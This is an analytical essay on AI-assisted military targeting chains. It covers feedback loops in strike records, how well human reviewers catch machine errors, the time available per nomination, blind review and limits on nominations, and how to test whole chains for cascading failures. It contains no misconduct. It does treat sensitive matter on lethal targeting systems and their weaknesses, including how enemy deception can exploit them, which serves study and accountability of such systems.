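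Strike records could behave worse than police records in one respect. The policing model assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate, but if a strike record counts every hit as a success, the success rate depends on the weapon's accuracy, not on the number of launchers. Two valleys would then produce successes at the same rate, as in the plain Pólya urn. If the original target list had three entries in the north and one in the south, the north would attract most of the strikes in 88 per cent of runs, even if every launcher was in the south. This holds only while the north has trucks left to hit. Unlike a street that patrols can revisit indefinitely, a truck can be destroyed only once, so the loop may stop early.

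Parts of this loop are documented in armed forces. According to Klare, Maven can already turn damage reports into new target lists. *The Criminal Imprecision of Algorithmic Warfare* (Suchman, 2025) cites Azmat Khan's New York Times analysis of more than 1,300 US assessments of reported civilian deaths between 2014 and 2018. Khan found that the military failed to investigate on the ground and failed to identify causes and lessons. Public evidence does not establish that a military has retrained a targeting model on strikes whose victims nobody identified, which is the remaining link in the loop. An investigator should therefore ask for the source of every training label instead of assuming that the loop exists. Even without retraining, staff may come to trust a rule because its strikes all appear as successes.

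Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that needs no change to the software. If 90 per cent of patrols go to one district and 10 per cent to the other, the operator discards the same percentages of the crimes that patrols discover in each. In the simulations this brought the estimates back to roughly the right ratio, although they remained noisy. A targeting staff could do something similar by recording search effort. Ninety trucks flagged in 900 drone hours in the north and ten flagged in 100 hours in the south are the same rate, so the map should show the same rate for both areas.

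This correction works only if the detections are right. If staff record rigs as launchers, it will accurately count objects that are not launchers. The army would also have to identify what it hit in a random sample of strikes, using ground reports or witnesses where it can reach them. Checking only the strikes that draw complaints would miss strikes in places with no journalists. These checks are slow and sometimes dangerous, and in a fast campaign the first results may arrive after thousands more strikes.

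### Whether counting narrows the evidence

A more radical criticism is that these remedies stay inside a system whose design limits in advance what form evidence can take. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde (2025), in *A Digitized, Efficient Model of War*, argue that militaries build a picture of the enemy from what their sensors can measure, leave out knowledge that doesn't fit, and then treat that picture as the enemy they are fighting. Their example is the Human Terrain Teams, which the US and its allies sent to Iraq and Afghanistan to gather cultural knowledge. In their account, the armed forces largely set this work aside as remote surveillance and targeting took over, because it was hard to fit into established procedures. A nomination form with fields for length, heat and position, for instance, has no place to record that a village's well ran dry last month, even if everyone who lives there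 knows it.

Barrett-Taylor and Wilde fear that users will become bound to such systems through a path dependency that nobody deliberately chose. Suchman makes a related point about a model's "ground truth", the labelled training examples that its developers treat as correct. The model reproduces the categories in those labels whenever it runs. Project Maven's first training set reportedly had 150,000 images, hand-labelled in 38 categories, including "ISIS pickup truck". A photograph of a pickup seldom shows its owner's allegiance. Once that category exists, more images and higher accuracy will not reveal the problem, because testers would measure accuracy against the same labels.

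Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary who launched Maven, has argued the opposite. He points out that people constantly misidentify targets in battle, and he considers it a moral imperative to pursue the hypothesis, in his words still "to be proven", that AI will do better. Suchman objects that automated systems cannot escape the limits of the knowledge people build into them. This is a good objection to the hope that software will fix a bad category, but a weaker one to the claim that software can apply a good category more consistently than a tired analyst.

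Fixed procedures also restrain arbitrary choices. Borden (1998), in *Human Intuition and Decision-Making Systems*, notes that the order in which people receive data can distort their conclusions, and that even rudimentary formulas generally do better. A formula that combines the call, the radar return and the farmer's report gives 6 per cent whatever order they arrive in. Rules can also restrain commanders. From 2011 the US military required higher-level approval for any strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. Critics reply that such a cut-off encourages staff to treat anything below it as acceptable.

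How much a rule restrains targeting depends on who can change it. By the Israeli officers' account, Lavender's cut-off could be moved, which made it about as flexible as the judgement it was supposed to discipline. Neither Barrett-Taylor and Wilde nor Suchman compares the error rates of targeting with and without quantification, so their case is strongest as a warning about what a system leaves out. It would be reasonable to keep the formula and add a free-text objection that blocks a nomination until a named person answers it. The villager's remark about the well could then hold up a nomination, even though nobody could score it.

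### Expiry dates, contrary searches and reopened nominations

Expiry dates are the simplest way to stop an early choice from lasting indefinitely. They suit buildings on a target list, where the main danger is that an entry is out of date. They are much less effective against a feedback loop. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues deleted each record with a probability of 1 per cent a day, which removed half of any batch in about 69 days. The system still eventually sent every patrol to one district, because the new records came from the same places as the old ones. An expired entry should therefore lead to a check by someone who has not seen the old conclusion, or by a sensor that did not contribute to it.

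Requiring a search for contrary evidence deals with this more directly. Army Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021) reports that the Kabul review recommended placing a red team, people whose job is to question conclusions, with the strike team. Page's Balancing Process, an urn in which each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, shows why this could help, because an early run of one colour no longer determines the result. But that urn always returns to an even split. A red team that had to object to every target would likewise keep all of them in doubt, including the real launchers.

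Requiring a search is better than requiring a particular result. Before the drone flies, staff would write down what they expect to see if the truck is a rig, and how finding it would affect the nomination. Writing this down first makes it harder to explain away an awkward observation. Among the Patriot officers, early information prevailed when they explained such observations away. The search takes time and uses drone hours that another target might have needed. Under an imminent threat, a commander could reasonably limit it to one question whose answer could change the decision.

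Rules for reopening a nomination deal with evidence that arrives late. In *Breaking the Path of Institutional Development*, Crouch and Farrell (2002) object to deterministic uses of path dependence. They point out that the Pólya urn leaves alternative paths open, and that people can take them when they see a need to change. In a targeting chain, the people best placed to see that need may be translators or sensor operators, who have no authority over the strike. A rule could therefore suspend the nomination automatically when the tracker loses the truck, when someone changes an earlier label, or when new evidence lowers the probability below the level that justified the nomination. In the example, the radar return would trigger a suspension by lowering the probability to 20 per cent.

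Such a rule adds little work because it uses evidence that the chain already receives, but it has no effect if nobody collects that evidence. An enemy who learned of the rule could also leave drill pipe beside every launcher to trigger a suspension. The threshold has to ignore small movements, or staff will start lifting suspensions without reading the reason. The rule must also specify what happens if an aircraft is ten minutes away and nobody answers. Holding fire by default may let a launcher escape, while continuing by default would disable the rule whenever staff are busy.

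## Judging whether human review stops an error

Someone still has to examine a suspended nomination. When critics ask what keeps a mistake in the chain from ending in a strike, armed forces usually point to the person who approves strikes. That person may notice that the "launcher" is a drilling rig, or may approve the strike because all the information on the screen agrees.

### The official case for human control

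Under US doctrine, commanders keep the authority to approve strikes, however much software contributed to the nomination. "Humans are always in the loop in this process," Admiral Cooper told a Pentagon briefing in April 2026, according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. In a news report that Jewish World Review republished, a Central Command spokesman said that the tools do not make targeting decisions and that target selection follows a rigorous legal process. In a memo of 26 May, Cooper also reminded commanders that protecting civilian life was a key part of their job, according to Breaking Defense's *In memo to CENTCOM leaders, Cooper warns of duty to protect civilians* (2026). Israel's army also holds that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force, according to the legal journal *JUSTICE*.

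The best argument for this arrangement is that faster software leaves people more time to think. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that users will leave technical details to the system and spend more time on questions such as whether a strike is lawful. Suppose an analyst used to need 50 minutes to gather the evidence on a truck and had 10 minutes left to question it. If software gathers the evidence in 5 minutes, the analyst can question it for 55. But if the analyst is given four trucks to review in that hour, each still gets only 10 minutes of questioning, and the review is no more thorough than before. It may even be worse, because people who gather evidence by hand learn where it is weak.

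The written rules don't determine which of these happens. A U.S. Department of Defense directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but most software in a targeting chain is decision support. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive, and Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the defence secretary how the department would limit the risks if the update curtailed human judgement. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would write the directive's phrase into law and add "ultimate human responsibility", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Neither phrase specifies how much time or evidence a reviewer should have.

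The official position may also change. In June 2026, the Russian outlet Sputnik, relaying Western press reports, said that people still initiate action under revised US targeting doctrine, but that the doctrine describes possible future systems in which AI would initiate action under human control.

### Four conditions for catching an error

To catch an error from earlier in the chain, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the chain, enough time, knowledge of how the modules fail, and the power to stop a strike without penalty. Devitt's chapter on civilian harm caused by teams of people and AI sets a similar test for moral blame, requiring that people know the situation, are able to intervene and are free to decide. By that test, it would be unfair to blame a reviewer who had only the authority to sign.

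The other conditions achieve little if the reviewer has no outside evidence. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, point out that people may keep their authority while the way the system ranks and frames information narrows their judgement. A reviewer who sees the label "launcher", the matching video frame and a summary of fused reports can notice if they contradict each other, but not if all three share a mistake. To check this condition, an auditor can take 50 past nominations, list everything the reviewer opened before deciding, and trace each item to its original source.

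The same logs should show how long each reviewer had the file open. For comparison, the auditor should have a trained analyst work through several nominations in calm conditions, including calling the translator and searching for older pictures of the yard. If each nomination takes the analyst 25 minutes and the typical approval took 4, reviewers were probably skipping checks. Short times are more informative than long ones because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

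Devitt writes that people need to know the unusual cases in which software combines information unreliably. Reviewers should be able to name the objects that their image model confuses with launchers, and explain what happens to the label when the tracker loses a truck. An interview can test this quickly. A harder test is to add nominations with known errors to a training session and count how many the reviewers stop. The errors should come from the chain they review, since a general course on AI won't teach them that this model mistakes folded masts for missile tubes.

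Reviewers who have formal authority to stop a nomination may still be discouraged from using it. An auditor should compare the work involved in each choice, because a procedure that requires one click to approve and a written justification to reject favours approval. The auditor can also find out what happened to the last ten people who stopped a nomination. The rejection rate is useful if the auditor knows how many nominations were wrong before review. If 10 per cent were wrong and reviewers rejected 1 per cent, they caught at most a tenth of the errors. Without knowing the error rate before review, the auditor can't tell whether a low rejection rate means that reviewers miss errors or that the chain makes few.

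### Whether reviewers follow the machine

Automation bias means either acting on a system's wrong advice or failing to act because the system raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice even when it is good. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, while those with a little experience relied on it too much. The bias levelled off among the most experienced. But the participants were members of the public, surveyed in 2022.

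*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) repeated the test with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 of the earlier respondents, all aged 25 or under with some university education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

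In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, according to the paper's adjusted model. Training may explain the difference, but the experiment could not isolate its effect.

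The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably greatly overstate aversion to the advice, because they seem to include rounds in which people were already right and had no reason to switch. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as all their easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). Cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice. If they did equally well here, about 200 of their 229 "rejections" were correct first answers. In the other 30 or so, cadets would have kept a wrong answer despite correct advice, which is roughly half of the cases that needed correcting.

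Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch their answers when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the adviser's accuracy in the experiment was random, so the description did not indicate whether the advice was right. A supplier's assurances could similarly make a reviewer more willing to accept a system's output. The cadets also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, which may have made them less susceptible to it, whereas a reviewer in a targeting chain usually sees the label first.

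Israeli personnel showed no automation bias in a more realistic setting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Shandler and Gross, tested 2,015 of them in two experiments with a replica of a real targeting system. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), they were less willing to approve strikes when the information came from software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the expected civilian harm was high. More detailed information removed the difference. It also led to more thoughtful evaluation, according to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

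Being willing to approve is different from being able to spot an error, though. A reviewer who distrusts all software equally will reject both launchers and rigs. Extra detail about the truck could also mislead the reviewer, since it would come from the same chain of software as the truck's label.

In an Australian study, software labels made no detectable difference to officer cadets' decisions about whether to shoot. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 cadets 12 clips each of a stranger near friendly soldiers and asked them whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels in the style of image-recognition software, some had wrong ones, and some had none.

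The cadets' decisions left room for improvement. If the published coefficients come from a standard logit model, they imply that in the clearer version of one series, cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only 29 per cent when the object was a camera. Correct labels did not measurably improve their decisions. But the experiment was small, and its results for those clips are compatible with correct labels lowering the odds of a right decision by a third or raising them by half. The instructions had also warned the cadets that labels might be wrong.

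*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) limits the finding to simple situations in which people trust their own eyes. Someone reviewing a risk score based on phone records has no scene to look at.

Whether human review stops an error also depends on the reviewer's motivation. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did tasks from their own field, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for trained officers, but an officer on the two-hundredth nomination of a night shift may behave more like a hurried online worker than an expert in a short study.

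A more accurate chain can make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets in these experiments judged ten aircraft or twelve clips, and wrong advice was common. If a reviewer handles 35 nominations a day and one in a hundred is wrong, the reviewer would receive a wrong one about every three days.

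Overruling a machine can be just as deadly as accepting its mistakes. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. These experiments and cases count against the idea that trained people approve whatever the screen shows, but they don't establish that people can tell when the machine is wrong.

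### How much time each nomination gets

The time available for each review is the staff hours spent on reviewing divided by the number of nominations. If each nomination needs several reviews, the divisor is the total number of reviews.

*Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026) counts over 13,500 strikes on Iran in 38 days, or about 355 a day. The table combines that pace with invented staff numbers: ten reviewers who each review for 12 hours a day, and one legal adviser's post, staffed around the clock, where every file is reviewed. The first row uses Shereshevsky's illustration of an AI system that generates 50 targets a day, compared with 100 a year from a human-led process. The last row roughly matches the pace of the first day of the Iran campaign.

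| Nominations a day | Time each, shared among ten reviewers | Time each for the legal adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 144 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 355 | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 1,000 | 7 minutes | 86 seconds |

The legal adviser's column matters more, because the busiest person who must see every file sets the limit. Adding analysts would increase that person's workload if the analysts produced more nominations.

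Real figures would probably be lower. If staff reject two nominations for each one they approve, 355 strikes require 1,065 reviews, which is close to the bottom row. Meetings and meals might halve the time again. But staff may have reviewed many of the early targets in Iran before the war, because those came from an existing list.

The calculation can also show when workload does not explain fast review. Reports from Gaza described reviews of 20 seconds per target, a figure Kahn and colleagues consider likely incorrect. At that rate, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 17 twelve-hour shifts, so a staff shortage alone would not have forced anyone to work that fast.

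### Several approvals of the same summary

A strike may need approval from an analyst, a lawyer and a commander. If each independently caught half of the wrong nominations, only one in eight would get through. But suppose all three read the same one-page summary, and only 20 of 100 wrong nominations have a mistake that is visible in it. If each reviewer catches half of the visible mistakes that reach them, the three together catch 17 or 18, and more than 80 wrong nominations get through. Adding more reviewers who read the same summary could not reduce that number below 80. A single reviewer who checked the original evidence and caught half of all errors would let 50 through.

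Approvals add more protection if the reviewers consider different questions. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. The second question is useful because a lawful strike can still split a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people. But Summers's example, a strike on a senior commander in a crowded area, starts from a positive identification. Both advisers could do their work perfectly and still miss that a truck had been mistaken for a launcher.

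The commander may then take their signatures as two more confirmations of the label. A procedure should therefore name one person who must establish from the original evidence what the target is, and the approval form should show which question each signer answered.

### Blind review, pauses and limits on nominations

Summers argues that Western militaries cannot maintain their current form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it before fully integrating these systems. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

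Blind second review is the best-supported of the possible changes. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti (2025), who found that the most effective designs against automation bias make people verify the output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. In a blind review, a second analyst receives the drone video and the intercept without the label, the score or the first analyst's conclusion. The analyst writes down what the vehicle is, and only then sees the label. Some files should show trucks that nobody nominated, because otherwise the analyst will know that every file contains a suspected launcher.

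RUSI warned that cross-checking by several people would occupy many analysts and cancel some of the efficiency that AI brings. Spending 20 minutes on each of 355 strikes a day would take about 118 hours, or ten analysts on 12-hour shifts, and twenty analysts if half the files are fillers. That is few compared with the 2,000 people whose output 20 people reportedly matched using Maven. The delay could be a bigger problem than the staffing, because a launcher may leave within 20 minutes. Blind review also can't resolve an ambiguous video.

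A mandatory pause needs no extra staff, but it adds no evidence, and reviewers may spend a ten-minute wait on the next file. The pause is more useful if they spend it searching for contrary evidence. Its length should depend on the target, since a delay does almost no harm when the target is a building that has stood for ten years. Commanders also need to know when staff skip the pause, because people reportedly bypassed warnings before the Minab strike.

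Limiting nominations directly reduces reviewers' workload. If a proper review takes 30 minutes, ten reviewers working 12 hours each can complete 240 a day. At 355 nominations a day, about a third of the targets would have to wait, and some would move or fire in the meantime. Somebody also has to choose which 240 to review first. If the software ranks them, its mistakes will influence which targets people examine.

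The limit should be lower than the reviewers' maximum capacity, because nominations arrive in bursts. A lawyer who averages ten minutes per file can handle six an hour. If five files an hour arrive at random and the time to review each one varies randomly, a file waits about 50 minutes on average before the lawyer opens it. At five and a half an hour, the average wait is 110 minutes, and the pressure to hurry grows with the queue.

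A military could also restrict which targets it strikes with AI assistance. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany suggest allowing AI-assisted strikes only against high-value targets, or presuming such strikes illegal above a fixed level of civilian harm. They are mainly concerned that software makes lawful destruction possible on a much larger scale, but fewer targets would also leave more time for each review. Shereshevsky concedes that "high value" is hard to define and that an enemy might respond by moving its forces in among civilians. The limit would also depend on the chain's own labels, so if the software had mistaken the drilling foreman for a senior commander, he would still count as a high-value target.

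## Testing the whole chain before it is used

Reviewers have fewer mistakes to catch if testers find the chain's weak points first. Testing one module at a time is easiest because each supplier can check its own product. But the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) cautions that technical measures of modules and systems may not reflect how well they work in operations.

### Why module tests miss cascades

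Suppose each of the six steps in F2T2EA can face five conditions, such as clear weather, dust, snow, darkness and a weak data link. Testing each module in each condition takes 30 tests (6 × 5). The whole chain has 15,625 combinations (5⁶) because conditions can change between steps. For example, a drone may find the truck in clear weather and lose the data link while tracking it. Testing them all at ten combinations a day would take more than four years.

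The choice of model multiplies this number. In May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight (Kane and Chaudhry, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, 2026). If just one step could run on a model from any of the eight vendors, there would be 125,000 combinations.

Testers can cover the combinations with fewer tests by using combinatorial testing, one of the methods listed in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024). With 25 well-chosen tests, they can cover every pairing of a condition at one step with a condition at another, which would reveal a failure that occurs only with snow at the find step and a weak data link at the track step. They can cover every set of three conditions with 125 tests, but those tests would catch only a fifth of the failures that need four particular conditions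 at once.

A fault can also lie between two modules that both work. Ding's *Machine Failing* describes a possible example from the USS Vincennes. By one reconstruction, the ship's combat system gave the Iranian airliner a new track number without alerting anyone. When the crew asked about the old number, the system had already assigned it to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. If so, the crew received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. Separate tests of the radar and the display would probably have found nothing wrong.

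Updates cause a similar problem, because each module's inputs are another module's outputs. Suppose a new image model draws tighter boxes around vehicles, but the tracker's developers tuned it to the old, looser ones. The image model passes its own test with a better score than before. The tracker also passes if testers use stored boxes from the old version, but it starts losing trucks once the two run together. In a correction cascade, later modules may even depend on an earlier module's errors.

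### How many trials can rule out a rare failure

Suppose a chain picks the wrong target in a share p of trials. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If no failures occur, the upper limit on p at 95 per cent confidence is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent. That value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Testers therefore need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chain fails less than once in 1,000 trials.

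The table applies this rule to a campaign of 13,000 strikes, the size of the US campaign against Iran, treating each strike as one trial.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure | Wrong strikes expected in 13,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 130 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 13 |
| 1 in 13,000 | 39,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 253,000 | 760,000 | 0.05 |

At the rate in the last row, the campaign would have a 95 per cent chance of containing no wrong strike. No military could run 760,000 realistic trials of each version of its software. A chain that passes 3,000 trials may fail much less often than 1 time in 1,000, but the test can't establish that. If one trial fails, supporting the 1-in-1,000 claim takes about 4,700 trials. If engineers then fix the fault, they have changed the chain, so strictly speaking the count starts again.

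The number of errors also depends on the pace of decisions. Kane and Chaudhry cite a public goal of using Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality" targeting decisions an hour. At that pace, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one wrong decision an hour on average.

The rule also requires trials that are independent and resemble the war. Replaying 30 recorded scenes 100 times each gives 3,000 results, but if the software reacts the same way each time, they count as about 30 trials. The upper bound is then 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

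Suppose a chain mistakes every drilling rig for a launcher and makes no other errors. If one object in 1,000 on the test range is a rig, the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. In a dry region where one object in 20 is a rig, the rate is 50 times as high. Testers can reduce this risk by testing rigs separately. If the chain handles 300 different rigs without a mistake, its failure rate for rigs is probably below 1 per cent. Rigs would then cause fewer than one failure per 100,000 objects on the test range and fewer than one per 2,000 in the dry region. This method needs far fewer trials than random testing, but it covers only the kinds of object that testers thought to include.

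### What the published accuracy figures measured

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (December 2021) reported that a US Air Force targeting model had 90 per cent confidence in its answers but was only 25 per cent accurate in practice. In a widely repeated version of the story, which Khlaaf gives in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), the Air Force believed the model was 90 per cent accurate, but that figure did not come from any measurement of accuracy.

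The experimental model first received data from a sensor looking for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" and blamed the training data. A test exposed the problem, so the case is not evidence that a model with good test results failed in the field.

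It is still a serious warning for a chain, because later steps may use the confidence score. A score of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1 for a launcher, while an accuracy of 25 per cent means odds of 1 to 3. Suppose the next step adds a radar return that a rig is four times as likely as a launcher to produce. Staff who trust the score would still put the chance of a launcher at 69 per cent, when the correct figure would be 8 per cent.

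The published figures for Maven are also old. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 per cent accuracy a week after its first combat trials began in the Middle East in late 2017. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on the project, reports that the models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground.

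In the best-known comparison, from the XVIII Airborne Corps, Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, as of 2024. Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* relayed these figures from Bloomberg. Khlaaf puts Maven's average as low as 50 per cent and compares this to flipping a coin. The coin comparison would be fair only if there were two equally common answers. Random guessing among the 38 categories in Maven's first training set would be right less than 3 per cent of the time.

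A more important weakness is that none of these percentages separates missed targets from false ones. They also measure only recognition, not the chain that acts on it.

Kane and Chaudhry found no public accuracy figure for Maven newer than 2024, so nobody outside the programme can say whether it now matches human analysts. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson describes how staff supporting Ukraine in 2022 gathered new images and had Maven's algorithms retrained overnight because the existing versions were unsuited to snow and tanks. Manson also says that target recognition on board drones has not yet succeeded, partly because the software was hard to integrate with many different aircraft.

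A more recent test, a 2025 Air Force exercise called DASH-2, covered planning. AI tools wrote ten plans for striking a set of targets in about eight seconds, while human staff wrote three in about 16 minutes. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. The tools were about 400 times as fast per plan, but a fair comparison would include the time people need to find the bad plans.

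### Whether cascades can be prevented

Researchers disagree about how much any test can achieve. The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accidents theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex, so that their many parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so that a small fault spreads before anyone can intervene. Handling complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the equipment, but handling tight coupling requires central control, and organisations struggle to provide both at once. If the theory is right, testing will find some cascades of errors but never all of them, and it would be safer to loosen the chain, for example by leaving time between nominating a target and striking it.

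Supporters of high-reliability organisation theory are more optimistic. They point to the US Navy's nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, which have excellent safety records despite their complexity, and credit crews who defer to expertise, learn from failures and shift authority as the situation requires. If they are right, a well-run staff can stop most cascades while the chain is in use. Ding objects that many of these studies covered operations outside combat, where safety did not have to compete with other goals.

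Ding's own theory is that the cause lies in how the software is developed. Contractors usually build military software in a fixed sequence, the waterfall model, in which users try the product only near the end. By then, changing the basic design is difficult and expensive. If Ding is right, many cascades can be prevented, but mostly before there is a finished chain to test.

The Patriot air defence system provides evidence for all three. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The software had a timing error that grew the longer the system ran without a restart. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted anyone would run the system that long. A short test would have missed the error. Asking the crews how they used the system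 would probably have shown that the error mattered, which supports Ding.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the battery with a missile. These three incidents made up a quarter of the system's 12 engagements. Even 12 engagements without a mistake would have been compatible with a failure rate of up to 22 per cent.

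The F/A-18 case fits Perrow's account best. When several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false ballistic missile track. Ding considers this failure relatively unpredictable. Testing one battery alone could not have revealed it, though testing several side by side might have.

Other faults were already known. Training exercises had shown that the system had trouble telling friend from foe, and operational tests had shown that it might mistake aircraft for missiles that home in on radars. Nobody had corrected the second fault or taught operators about it. The crews were also inexperienced and relied too heavily on the automated output, as high-reliability theory would predict. But they had about a minute to decide, and Ding doubts that more experience would have helped much.

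The Patriot cases suggest that many cascades are preventable but that a few will escape any realistic test. Ding chose well-known accidents, so the cases don't establish how common each cause is. They do show that finding a fault is not enough, so a test report should name the person who must fix each serious fault and list which uses of the chain are off limits until it is fixed.

Ding favours frequent releases with early feedback from users. Ding's main example is the software that scheduled flights for the 2021 Kabul evacuation. When it could not handle the number of flights, engineers repaired it within 12 hours. But each repair produces a version that nobody has tested 3,000 times. That risk is reasonable for a flight schedule but much harder to accept for a program that nominates people as targets.

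### Four methods and what they can miss

Hazard analysis can start before there is software to run. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, draw a diagram of who does what and mark every point where a person and a machine exchange information. At each point they ask how the output could fail. It could be inaccurate or biased, vary when the same input is repeated, change sharply after a small change in input, misstate its uncertainty, or break down in unfamiliar conditions. They then trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. Six steps have five hand-overs between them, so checking each hand-over for these six types of failure gives 30 entries, which a small team could work through in days.

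The forward tracing shows whether a later step would dampen an error or enlarge it. Suppose the truck's score wavers between 58 and 62 per cent and the cut-off is 60, so the label "launcher" keeps appearing and disappearing. A designer can stop this with hysteresis, which here means switching the label on at 65 per cent and off only below 50. The label then becomes path dependent, because a truck now at 55 per cent has it only if its score reached 65 earlier and has not fallen below 50 since.

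Larwood and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented air traffic control system, so they offer no evidence of how many real failures it would find. The method can't reveal an interaction that nobody imagines, and it doesn't estimate failure rates.

Testers can measure some of those rates by deliberately inserting faults. They take a copy of the chain that has no connection to real weapons, change the label on a known drilling rig to "launcher", and record which later step, if any, catches the mistake. They can do the same with an outdated address or a phone that has changed hands. If they insert 150 false labels and none leads to an approved strike, probably fewer than 2 per cent of such errors would get that far. If the find step mislabels 5 per cent of trucks, fewer than 1 truck in 1,000 would then be wrongly struck because of a false label. This method needs 150 trials instead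 of 3,000, although the 5 per cent figure also has to come from a good test.

The result depends on how realistic the faults are. The Pentagon's manual describes fuzz testing, which feeds software random and unexpected inputs, and negative testing, which uses invalid ones. Both are good at finding crashes and missing checks, but the most dangerous errors in targeting look valid, such as a plausible label with a high score. A randomly chosen false label may also be easier to catch than a real mistake, because if the find step mislabels a real rig, the fix step is more likely to mislabel it too.

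End-to-end exercises include the people, networks and time pressure that the first two methods leave out. They can reveal user behaviour that designers did not expect and that module tests would miss. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that in tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help.

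Exercises are often too predictable. In early trials of the Vincennes' combat system, threats came only from a known area, and crews could tell from aircraft leaving the range that an attack was about to begin. Exercises should include some rigs among the trucks under netting, and the crew should not know how many, as in a blind review.

Realistic exercises also need space and equipment. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) of the Pentagon's independent test office, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), acknowledges that live testing across all combat scenarios is not feasible. Its chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for realistic command networks that link sensors to weapons across the services, using live, recorded or simulated data. Simulation makes thousands of trials practical, but DOT&E warns that adversaries develop weapons faster than testers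 can validate detailed models of them. If testers use the same simulated truck for the find and fix steps, a flaw in it distorts the results of both.

Enemy deception limits what any of these tests can show. The 3/n rule holds only if wartime cases resemble those in the trials, but an enemy looks for the cases that the chain handles worst. A clean record in trials where nobody tries to deceive the chain therefore does not bound the failure rate against an enemy who does. A separate team that tries to mislead the chain can find some weaknesses, but its success rate depends on its own skill and does not predict the enemy's.

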